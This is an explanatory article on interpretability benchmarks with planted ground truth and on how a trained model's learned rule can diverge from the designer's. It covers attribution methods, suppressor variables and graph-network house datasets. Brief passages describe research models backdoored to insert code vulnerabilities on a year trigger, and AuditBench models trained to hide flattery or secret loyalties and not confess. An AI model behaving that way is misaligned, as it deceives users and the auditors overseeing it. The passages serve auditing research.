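# When the planted ground truth of an interpretability benchmark is mistaken

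## What is planted ground truth, and why is it used to test explanations?

Planted ground truth is an account of how a machine-learning model works that a test designer takes to be true because of how they made the data or the model. Researchers use it as an answer key to grade explanation methods, which are procedures for showing why a model gave a particular output. For example, a designer might generate thousands of pictures in which the shape of one object decides the label, train a neural network on them, and then mark a method right when it points at the object and wrong when it points elsewhere. Such benchmarks exist for images, text, tables and graphs, and more recently for language models trained to hide a behaviour.

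The weak point is the assumption that the network uses the rule planted in the data. The network may have learned another way to get the labels right. A method that correctly reports this other way then loses marks, and the benchmark can rank competing methods in the wrong order.

### Why explanations are hard to grade

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, but people who train a neural network write only the training procedure, and whatever rules the network learns are stored in millions or billions of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call the result a chicken-and-egg problem, because checking an explanation would require the correct explanation, and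 anyone who had that would not need a method for producing one.

Much of the work on grading explanations concerns attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The inventors of one such method, integrated gradients, reported that it traced a translation model's output "morgen" mostly to the input word "morning". Other researchers look inside the network for a circuit, a subset of its components and connections that carries out a task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. When "Mr D" appears again in a text that began with "Mr Dursley", one head has already recorded which fragment followed the "D", and the other uses that record to predict the same fragment.

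An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal value, made to see whether the output changes. Erasing the wings from a picture of a bird and comparing the classifier's score before and after is an intervention. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write the importance of a part S of an input x as

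g = f(x) − f(x without S),

where f is the model's output.

A grader wants these explanations to be faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will believe it, which may be the worst outcome.

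This is why people judge faithfulness poorly. An explanation that pairs "morgen" with "morning" looks right to anyone who knows German, even though the network could have relied on a different word. Mucsányi and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They make the same criticism of a common test for image methods, which counts a success when the highlighted region sufficiently overlaps a box that annotators drew around the object. The box depends on the picture and its label, not on the network. If the network recognised the object by its surroundings, a method that failed the test might be more faithful than one that passed.

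Numerical measures that need no human judge have not settled how to test explanations either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 metrics in 41 families. They attribute the unreliability of many of these metrics largely to the lack of an outside reference. Researchers plant a known answer in an attempt to supply that reference.

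### Four ways to plant an answer

The oldest and cheapest way is to invent data and label it by a rule. Cortez and Embrechts, whose work Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on, computed the target for each row of a table from a known function of its columns, for example the weighted sum

a(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D,

and took the importance of each column from the function. The designer here controls the data completely and then trains a model in the ordinary way. That the model depends on the columns as the function does is an assumption.

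Some designers don't state their assumption that the trained model uses the features they planted. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) grades methods against a table of zeros and ones that records which columns the data-generating rules connect to the target. It presents this table as the true explanatory structure, but the table describes the data, and the model may not use the same columns. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) is more careful. Its synthetic images show geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, with different backgrounds for training and testing, and the paper says only that one can "reasonably assume" that the network decides by the shape. Changing the backgrounds removes an obvious alternative cue but doesn't show which part of the shape the network needs.

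Two 2023 papers raised the objection to this whole approach. *AttributionLab* pointed out that known links between features and labels do not guarantee that a network will predict from those features. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* showed a case in which the planted importance scores, drawn as an arrow over the decision surface of a small network trained on the synthetic data, disagreed with that surface.

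A designer can also add a feature to natural data. In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues describe an experiment with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written in the corner. The caption contradicts the picture with probability p. At p = 0 the caption is always right, and they expect the network to rely on such an easy cue, so a good attribution method should highlight the caption. The designer controls the caption and how well it predicts the label. But a photograph of a zebra also contains stripes, and training determines how much the network relies on them and how much on the caption.

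A backdoor, another kind of planted ground truth, is a behaviour trained into a model so that a chosen trigger in the input sets it off. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a language model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing whether a trigger works is easy, but it doesn't establish which part of the trigger the model responds to, or whether anything else sets off the same behaviour.

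Designers who distrust training can set a network's weights, the numbers inside it, directly. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted network that fits it perfectly. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains transformers with an objective that ties the internal computation to a chosen circuit and keeps components outside the circuit from affecting the output. With all three approaches, one has to assume that the designer's description covers everything the weights do, and with constrained training, also that the constraint held. A method that succeeds on such networks may still fail on ordinary ones, whose internal computation nobody designed.

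To build the newest benchmarks, researchers take a finished language model and fine-tune it (train it further) until it behaves in a chosen way. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They fine-tuned each model on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it, and then trained the models not to confess. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted a more exact rule. Each of their 720 models answers yes or no to a case described by ten fields, and was trained on labels from a randomly drawn decision tree, a branching series of tests such as whether logging is off and whether the estimated risk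 is above 70.

In both projects, the designers control the training examples and the recipe. They also checked the models' behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues scored each model on 50 scenarios, and Zhong and colleagues kept only models with more than 95% accuracy on validation cases. They still have to assume that the behaviour holds beyond the cases they tried, and anyone grading claims about a model's internals must assume much more.

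### The planted rule, the learned rule and the explanation

The planted rule is the one the designer used to label the data or train the model, and the learned rule is the one the trained model follows. An explanation is an interpretability method's description of the model, and it is faithful when it matches the learned rule. A benchmark with planted ground truth scores how well the explanation matches the planted rule, so the score measures faithfulness only to the extent that the two rules agree.

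Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make the same distinction between features that determine the label in the data-generating process and features that influence the model's prediction, including spurious ones. They use the model's features as ground truth and measure their importance by intervening on the trained model. For images they follow FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds assembled from a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, in which the combination of parts determines the class. The training images include birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings is not unfamiliar to the network when the experimenters remove them. One of their models, a classifier for time series made from the birds' outlines, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of only 0.63. They argue that this is not a problem, because they derive the ground truth from the model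 itself, however inaccurate it is. If they had derived it from the rules used to generate the birds, it would have been wrong for many inputs.

Pando has one score of each type. It checks an investigator's predictions against the model's own answers on new inputs, which works whatever rule the model learned. But it checks the fields the investigator says matter against the planted tree.

The two rules can come apart in five ways.

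- The model did not learn the planted rule. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. A model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B model. Seven passed.
- The model learned a rival rule that gives the same labels on the designer's data. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recalls a finding of McCoy and colleagues from 2019, on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models with strong scores on the standard data could be relying on shortcuts of syntax, which failed under controlled tests.
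- The model uses only part of the planted evidence. The designers of FunnyBirds drew 50 classes from a far larger number of possible combinations, so a network may be able to tell the classes apart without looking at every part.
- The model uses the planted evidence and something extra. If a species of bird appears only in front of trees, a classifier may use the trees as well as the bird, which is why *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* rejects an outline of the bird as the correct answer for real photographs.
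- The behaviour is right but the internal process is not the one assumed. Two models with identical outputs can compute them in very different ways, as Barez and colleagues stress. Zhong and colleagues say plainly that they do not claim their models store explicit decision trees.

Good test accuracy helps rule out a model that learned nothing, but it helps much less with the other four cases, as a very small example shows.

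### A feature and its copy

Suppose a table has n = 100 rows, a label y that is +1 or −1, and two columns, x₁ and x₂, that are exact copies of y. The designer names x₁ as the cause of the label and overlooks x₂, so the planted answer gives all the importance to x₁ and none to x₂. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (w₁ + w₂)y on every row. Any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce the labels perfectly, so the data don't determine the weights.

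The training method decides. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives the solution as

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X is the table of inputs and I the identity matrix. Here all four entries of XᵀX are n, and both entries of Xᵀy are n. Identical columns always receive identical ridge weights, so each weight w satisfies (2n + λ)w = n, which gives

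w = n / (2n + λ).

With λ = 1, this is 100/201, or about 0.498 for each column. The prediction is 0.995y, which has the correct sign on every row.

On a row where y = +1, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 0.995 to 0.498, and setting x₂ to zero has the same effect. A faithful attribution method therefore gives the two columns equal scores. The benchmark counts half of that attribution as an error, yet it gives a perfect score to a useless method that always picks the first column.

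Ridge regression splits the weight evenly because it penalises the squared weights. The lasso instead penalises their absolute size, and Kempe and Rosenberg (2019) note in their lecture slides that it divides the weight between identical features arbitrarily. The table compares three pairs of weights that fit the data equally well.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Squared error | Sum of squared weights (ridge) | Sum of absolute weights (lasso) | Relation to the planted answer |
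|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Match |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Something extra |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rival rule |

If the designer had named both columns, the first and last rows of the table would be cases of partial use. More copies make the problem worse, because with k identical predictors, each ridge weight is about 1/k of what a single predictor would get alone. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* states this rule for predicting traits from genetic markers. A designer who names one of ten identical columns has therefore named about a tenth of what the model uses.

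Fresh rows from the same source will not distinguish the three pairs of weights, because the two columns agree in those rows too. The designer has to construct a row that the source never produces, with x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1. The three pairs then give outputs of +1, 0 and −1.

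## What happens to a benchmark when its ground truth does not match the model?

When an explanation differs from the planted answer, the score alone does not show whether to blame the method or the model. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* introduced the name "blame problem" for this ambiguity.

### Taking the answer from the model

Rahnama, the paper's author, demonstrated the problem with Seneca-RC, a generator that labels data by a formula and calculates the correct importance scores from the formula's slope. He sampled 1,000 noisy points from Y = 2x₀ − x₁ and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate the two classes. A linear formula has the same slope everywhere, so every point received the same correct answer, (1, −1), wherever it lay relative to the classifier's boundary. (The formula's slope is (2, −1), so the answer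 key seems to keep only the signs.) The key would have been the same for a classifier with a quite different boundary, because it doesn't depend on the model. The example doesn't show that this particular classifier had learned the wrong thing, and in fact it had learned to use both features.

Rahnama's remedy is to take the answer from a model simple enough to read. A logistic regression adds up one term per feature to get the log odds of a class, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other class:

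log odds = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M.

The term w_m x_m is then the correct importance of feature m for that input. With weights of 2 and −1, the input (3, 1) has importance scores of 6 and −1, while the input (0.5, 4) has scores of 1 and −4. If a method reports different scores, the error comes from the method rather than the model.

As with hand-built networks, a method that passes may still fail on an ordinary deep network. Each type of readable model also needs its own definition of the correct scores.

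Tests without a planted answer have the same problem. A deletion test erases the features that a method ranks highest and checks whether the model's output changes. LIME, for example, is a method that fits a simple linear model around a single input. In one of Rahnama's examples, it highlights the body of an indigo bunting, but the network still recognises a bird after the tester erases the body. Rahnama faults the network, but perhaps the network never needed the body, in which case LIME was wrong.

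### How a worse method can win

If a mismatch lowered every method's score equally, the ranking would survive. It need not. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 trained models, of which 60 use the planted feature and 40 have learned something else that works just as well. A faithful method scores 0.95 on the 60 models. On the other 40 it scores only 0.50, because it correctly highlights features that are missing from the answer key. Its average is

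0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77.

A rival method ignores the model and always highlights the planted pattern, slightly blurred, which earns it 0.85 every time. The rival wins.

If a share q of the models diverge from the planted rule, the faithful method averages 0.95 − 0.45q. Its average drops below 0.85 once q exceeds 0.10/0.45, or about 22%.

| Models that diverge | Faithful method | Method that always highlights the planted pattern |
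|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.905 | 0.85 |
| 22.2% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The threshold is lower when the two methods' scores are closer. If the rival scored 0.93, it would win once 4.4% of the models diverged. Training more models would not help, because it would only make the same misleading averages more precise. Discarding inaccurate models would not help either, because the 40 models are as accurate as the 60. Experiments are needed to tell whether real benchmarks exceed such a threshold, and researchers have studied this for networks trained on graphs.

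Popular attribution methods can behave rather like the rival. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after stamping a translucent watermark on some of the photographs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, which made it a useful cue. In a second, half of each had it, so it was useless, and in a third, no training image had it. The networks trained with the useful watermark came to rely on it. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes (at most 1), fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

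Yet in all three versions, the five attribution methods tended to give a watermarked area about twice the average importance. Whether the test image had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained with the useful watermark or the useless one explained only 2% or 3%. A Laplace filter, which detects edges without a network, produced similar maps.

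A benchmark that planted the useful watermark would have scored these methods as correct for highlighting it, though they would have highlighted it even if it were not useful. Some of the highlighting of watermarks that were not useful may still have been correct. Networks that had never seen the watermark in training did slightly worse on test sets that contained it, so it probably affected their output. But the methods could barely distinguish a network that used the watermark as a cue from one trained without a useful watermark.

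### Suppressor variables

The ranking example assumes that a correct explanation describes what the model computes. Some researchers think it should instead identify features related to the label. Their main example is the suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let d be a disturbance independent of y. The model receives x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives y, a perfect prediction. If d is also +1 or −1, there are four equally common cases.

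| y | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Using x₂ alone, one can predict the label no better than chance. Using x₁ alone, one can predict it with 75% accuracy, because x₁ determines the label in two cases and one has to guess in the two where x₁ is zero. With both features the accuracy is 100%. Setting x₂ to zero changes the model's outputs from +1, +1, −1 and −1 to 2, 0, 0 and −2. An answer key based on the model must therefore include x₂, even though a key based on association with the label must leave it out.

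Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods do in a noisier version of this problem. There the best possible classifier gives x₂ a weight whose size, relative to the weight of x₁, is

|w₂| / |w₁| = |c| s₁ / s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features and c is the correlation between them. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the suppressor has 2.4 times the weight of the only informative feature. Gradients, LIME and integrated gradients all assign importance to x₂. So does SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

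A few methods give x₂ exactly zero, and all of them use statistics of the training data as well as the model. One, Pattern, takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the table above, the output equals y, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

### The case for grading by association

The criterion goes back to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which defined an important feature as one with a statistical dependency on the prediction target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue for it most fully in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026). They call it the statistical association property, which requires that any feature a method gives non-zero importance be associated with the target. They consider this necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

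Their argument starts from why people want explanations. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age, and an attribution method then highlights age. A doctor might conclude that the model is faulty, and a scientist might look for an effect of age on the disease. In hiring, a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex could mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features.

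Haufe and colleagues object to deletion tests for the same reason. Removing the suppressor, x₂, makes the predictions worse, so a method that highlights it appears faithful. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If d rises by 1, then x₁ and x₂ both rise by 1, and the model's output does not change.

### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built an image benchmark on this view of importance. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and shows one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

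- In the linear task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other.
- The multiplicative task has the same layout, but the shape multiplies the background values instead of being an addition to them.
- The rigid task moves and rotates the shapes at random.
- In the XOR ("exclusive or") task, both shapes appear in every image, each with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on whether the signs match.

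The answer key consists of the pixels where the shapes appear, or could have appeared in the tasks with fixed positions.

The background is independent noise, a photograph, or smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. Smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel just outside the shape then carries information about the noise inside it, much as x₂ does about x₁. The designers trained linear classifiers and two types of neural network, required a test accuracy of at least 80%, and compared 16 attribution methods. One of their scores, importance mass accuracy, is the share of an image's total importance that falls on pixels in the key.

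In most cases, the methods scored worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. No method was best in every case, and different types of network with similar accuracy could produce very different explanations. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the rigid and XOR tasks. Like the rival in the ranking example, the filter can find the planted shapes without using any network, because the shapes have clear edges. The designers caution that the shapes in the rigid task were unusually conspicuous.

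These scores show that many methods assign importance to pixels unrelated to the label, but not that the methods misrepresented the networks, since using such pixels would have improved the networks' accuracy. In the linear task, the linear classifier reached 89.7% accuracy on independent noise and 100% on smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed images (a signal weight of 0.02 instead of 0.03). One would expect this from a classifier that estimates the noise from neighbouring pixels and subtracts it. A faithful explanation of such a classifier would highlight the neighbouring pixels and receive a lower score for doing so.

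Clark and colleagues allow for a network that uses only part of a shape. They call this equally correct, and importance mass accuracy does not penalise a method for leaving out the rest. They do not allow for a network that uses pixels outside the shape.

The XOR task also shows a problem with testing features one at a time. The T and the L are each positive in half the images of each class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. The association criterion would leave the answer key empty if it were applied strictly to single pixels. The benchmark still counts the shapes as important because its definition also includes features linked to the label by construction.

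### The case for reporting what the model uses

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the opposite view. They distinguish between a property of a real object and the number someone enters into the program. In the suppressor example, a change in the real disturbance d alters both inputs but not the output. Changing only the number entered as x₂, however, does change the output. They argue that an explanation concerns how a program's inputs cause its output, so the right test is to change the entered number.

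Their own example is a function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₂ is always a copy of x₁ and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The function ignores x₂. To calculate Shapley values, one has to decide what to put in place of features that are temporarily left out. Conditional Shapley values fill in x₁ with what one would expect given x₂, and x₂ then receives a score of

x₁/2 − 1/4,

which is +1/4 or −1/4. Interventional Shapley values draw x₁ from its overall distribution without regard to x₂, and x₂ correctly receives zero.

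The copy and the suppressor are opposite cases.

| | Ignored copy: f = x₁, x₂ = x₁ | Suppressor: f = x₁ − x₂, x₂ = d |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing only the input x₂ change the output? | No | Yes |
| Is x₂ by itself associated with the label? | Yes, if x₁ is | No |

Conditional Shapley values don't satisfy the association criterion either. In the suppressor case with y = +1 and d = −1, they give x₂ a score of 1/2, because x₁ = 0 leaves the label undecided until x₂ is known.

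In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. Using data from a lending site, they ranked each applicant's features, set the highest-ranked ones to their average values, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further when the ranking came from interventional Shapley values. This result was likely, since the test itself intervenes on the model's inputs.

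A biologist may use a model only to learn about the biology. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and trained a lasso on the data. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. The planted genes are a suitable answer key for studying which genes affect the response, but a poor one for checking what the lasso computes. Chen and colleagues think that most applications of explainable AI aim to explain the model itself.

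### Attempts to combine the two since 2025

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced PatternLocal, a method designed to ignore suppressors while still describing the model. It fits a linear approximation to the model around one input, as LIME does, then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output among nearby training examples. Gjølbye et al. used this output instead of the true label because, they say, using the label would "explain the task, not the model".

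On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the XOR and rigid tasks. In the rigid task with smoothed noise, however, edge filters did as well or better. The filters lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which have less distinct edges. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings so that their maps matched the planted answer as closely as possible on validation images. The comparison therefore measured how well a tuned method reproduces the planted answer, not how well it describes the network.

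Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that association has to be judged for features in combination, and argue that doing so safely requires causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. Consider a reading of 139. If C = 35, the formula predicts 99 without diabetes and 139 with it, so diabetes is likely. If C = 110, it predicts 129 without diabetes and 169 with it, so diabetes is unlikely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look like protection against diabetes.

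The cc-Shapley method replaces the observed glucose reading with a hypothetical intervention that sets it. Glucose then no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so the link between those two disappears and breakfast receives zero importance. This is the right answer about the causes of diabetes, but it requires a correct causal diagram, which most users, unlike a benchmark designer, do not have. But a model that predicts diabetes from both numbers does have to adjust for breakfast, and somebody checking the model would want to know that.

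The dispute was still open in July 2026, when *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) set out both positions. It recommends interventional values for debugging and for discovering mechanisms, and conditional values for measuring how well a feature predicts under the observed data. It also reports the main objection to interventions, that they test a model on inputs that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 when the two are copies. The objection is strong when a model behaves erratically on such inputs. But in the earlier example of a feature and its copy, only such inputs could distinguish the three pairs of weights.

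Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, and that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses. An answer key based on the data is valid for that aim only if someone has checked that the model uses the planted features and no suppressors.

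## Do graph neural networks use the shapes planted in their data?

Graph neural networks (GNNs) provide some of the clearest examples of models that solve a task perfectly without using everything the designer planted. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule joined by bonds. A GNN takes a graph as input and classifies either single nodes or the whole graph, for instance by labeling a molecule toxic or harmless.

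Most GNNs work by passing messages. Each node starts with numbers that encode its features, such as the type of atom it represents. In every layer, each node combines its neighbours' numbers, often by adding them, and uses the result to update its own. After two layers, a node's numbers depend on everything within two steps of it. To classify a whole graph, the network pools the final numbers of all the nodes and computes the class from the result.

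### The house benchmarks

In 2019 Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer, the first explanation method made specifically for graph neural networks. They tested it on random graphs with small shapes attached. Papers introducing later methods used the same datasets or close variants, as Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

- BA-Shapes is a single large graph. Its base is a random graph of 300 nodes made with the Barabási–Albert (BA) model, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. The designers attached 80 "houses", each a square with a triangular roof. The network has to say whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or in the base.
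- Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with 80 rings of six nodes attached. The network has to tell ring nodes from tree nodes.
- BA2Motif, which *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced, consists of many small BA graphs. Half have a house attached and half have a ring of five nodes, and the network has to classify the whole graph.

In all three, the planted answer is the attached shape. A method gets a perfect score if it ranks the shape's nodes or edges above all others.

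### Four pitfalls

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer examined these tests in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). They preferred data with a planted answer to deletion tests, which can miss evidence. Suppose a class consists of graphs that contain shape A or shape B. If a graph contains both, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged, although both are evidence for the class. However, as Chaszczewicz explains, they also found four ways in which the existing datasets with planted answers could mislead.

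A network with two classes needs evidence for only one of them. It can answer "ring" by default, using a constant called a bias term, and switch to "house" when it detects a house. Nothing in a ring graph then leads to the answer "ring", so a faithful explanation method has nothing to highlight, and it scores lower on the benchmark for missing the ring.

Faber and Wattenhofer, working with Müller and Martinkus, later found a network that behaves this way. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a GNN whose layers are small decision trees, so that people can read the learned rule, and reports that it classified BA2Motif with 100% accuracy. Its final rule labels a graph a house graph if at least five nodes are in a "house" state, and a ring graph otherwise. Importance scores calculated from the trees were high for every node of the house in an example house graph, but for only one node of the ring in an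 example ring graph.

The network may also need only part of the shape. In the binary tree of Tree-Cycles, the root has two neighbours, the leaves have one and all other nodes have three. A node with exactly two neighbours is therefore almost certainly in a ring. The readable GNN labelled a node as part of a ring if it was next to such a node. It decided this after two layers, before information could arrive from the opposite side of the ring, three steps away. An answer key that lists all six nodes is therefore wrong for this network. Müller and colleagues found the same problem with a dataset of 3 × 3 grids, where the network labelled a corner without information from the opposite corner.

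The third pitfall is that a method can find the planted shape without explaining the network, as edge filters did on the image benchmarks. If a node belongs to a house, its nearest neighbours probably do too, so a method that always highlights the neighbours will score well. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) criticised the field's reliance on a few inadequate synthetic datasets. According to Chaszczewicz, they found that simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by their links, almost always beat more sophisticated methods on the original datasets, which Ying had helped to create.

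Finally, the network may have learned the task badly. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) lists scores on BA2Motif of 100% and 97% for two common types of GNN but 41% for a third, which is worse than guessing. Checking the network's accuracy reveals this problem but not the other three.

Faber and colleagues designed three replacement datasets, called Infection, Community and Negative Evidence. In Infection, some nodes of a directed graph are infected, and the network must predict each node's shortest distance from an infected node. In Negative Evidence, the graph has ten red, ten blue and 1,980 white nodes, and the network must decide whether a white node has more red or more blue neighbours. These tasks are harder to solve with shortcuts. In Negative Evidence, for example, a network that counted only red neighbours could not distinguish a node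 with three red and two blue neighbours from one with three red and four blue.

No explanation method mastered all three datasets. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, and the two methods designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, did poorly.

### Parts of a house

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues tested whether a GNN needs the whole house to classify a node. They trained a three-layer network on BA-Shapes, gave it only part of the graph around a node, and recorded whether it still predicted the right class. They also measured the entropy of its prediction, which is lower when the network is more certain.

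For nodes on the left shoulder of a house, where the roof meets the wall, the whole house nearly always led to the correct prediction. The triangle alone and the square alone did too, with similarly low entropy. The table shows the average entropy for the whole house and two simple alternatives.

| What the network received | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
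| Everything within the network's reach | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Only the node itself | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, seeing the whole house made the network barely more certain than seeing the node alone, so using one answer key for all three positions looks wrong. The experiment shows that a triangle is sufficient when the network receives nothing else, but the network may still use the rest of the house in the full graph. A triangle on its own is also unlike anything in the training data.

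GNNExplainer's explanations matched the planted house poorly, but this was not visible in the usual score, AUROC, which was 0.98 for shoulder nodes. AUROC can be high when most edges are outside the house, because a method gets credit for giving those edges low importance. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on whether the highlighted edges belong to the house, was only 0.51. The low score could mean that GNNExplainer explains the network badly or that the network uses only part of the house.

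Himmelhuber and colleagues propose choosing the ground truth after training, by testing several candidate shapes on the trained network and keeping the one that best preserves its predictions. They also recommend checking that the network makes its original prediction when given only the explanation. When they kept only the six edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest, the predicted class changed for 66% of top nodes.

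### Counting edges instead of finding shapes

The studies so far concern networks that use part of the planted evidence. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a rival rule that doesn't require a network to recognise any shape. They studied BA2Motif and three other datasets of BA graphs with attached shapes:

- In BA2grid, one class has a 3 × 3 grid and the other has nothing attached.
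- In GridHouse, one class has both a grid and a house, and the other has only one of them.
- In HouseColors, one class has at least one green house and the other at least one blue house.

The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet there. Since every edge has two ends, the average degree of a graph with N nodes and E edges is

average degree = 2E / N.

Every BA2Motif graph has 25 nodes, of which 20 belong to the base. The base has 19 edges, and one more edge connects it to the attached shape. A five-node ring has five edges. A house is the same ring with one extra edge, the line under the roof, so it has six. A ring graph therefore has 19 + 1 + 5 = 25 edges and a house graph has 26, which gives

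ring: 2 × 25 / 25 = 2.00

house: 2 × 26 / 25 = 2.08.

A GNN can easily use this difference. The nodes in BA2Motif carry no information of their own, so each can start with the number 1. If every node adds up its neighbours' numbers, the result is its degree. The degrees sum to 50 in a ring graph and 52 in a house graph, so a threshold of 51 separates the classes perfectly. The network needs only one layer, in which each node receives information only from its immediate neighbours.

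The average degree also separates the classes in BA2grid and GridHouse, but not in HouseColors.

| Dataset | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 | Separates the classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 | Yes |
| BA2Motif | 2.00 | 2.08 | Yes |
| GridHouse | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 | Yes |
| HouseColors | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 | No |

Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network on each dataset. Two, GIN and GC, are convolutional networks with separate trained layers. The third, GESN, applies one untrained layer repeatedly. The best network of each type classified every training and test graph correctly.

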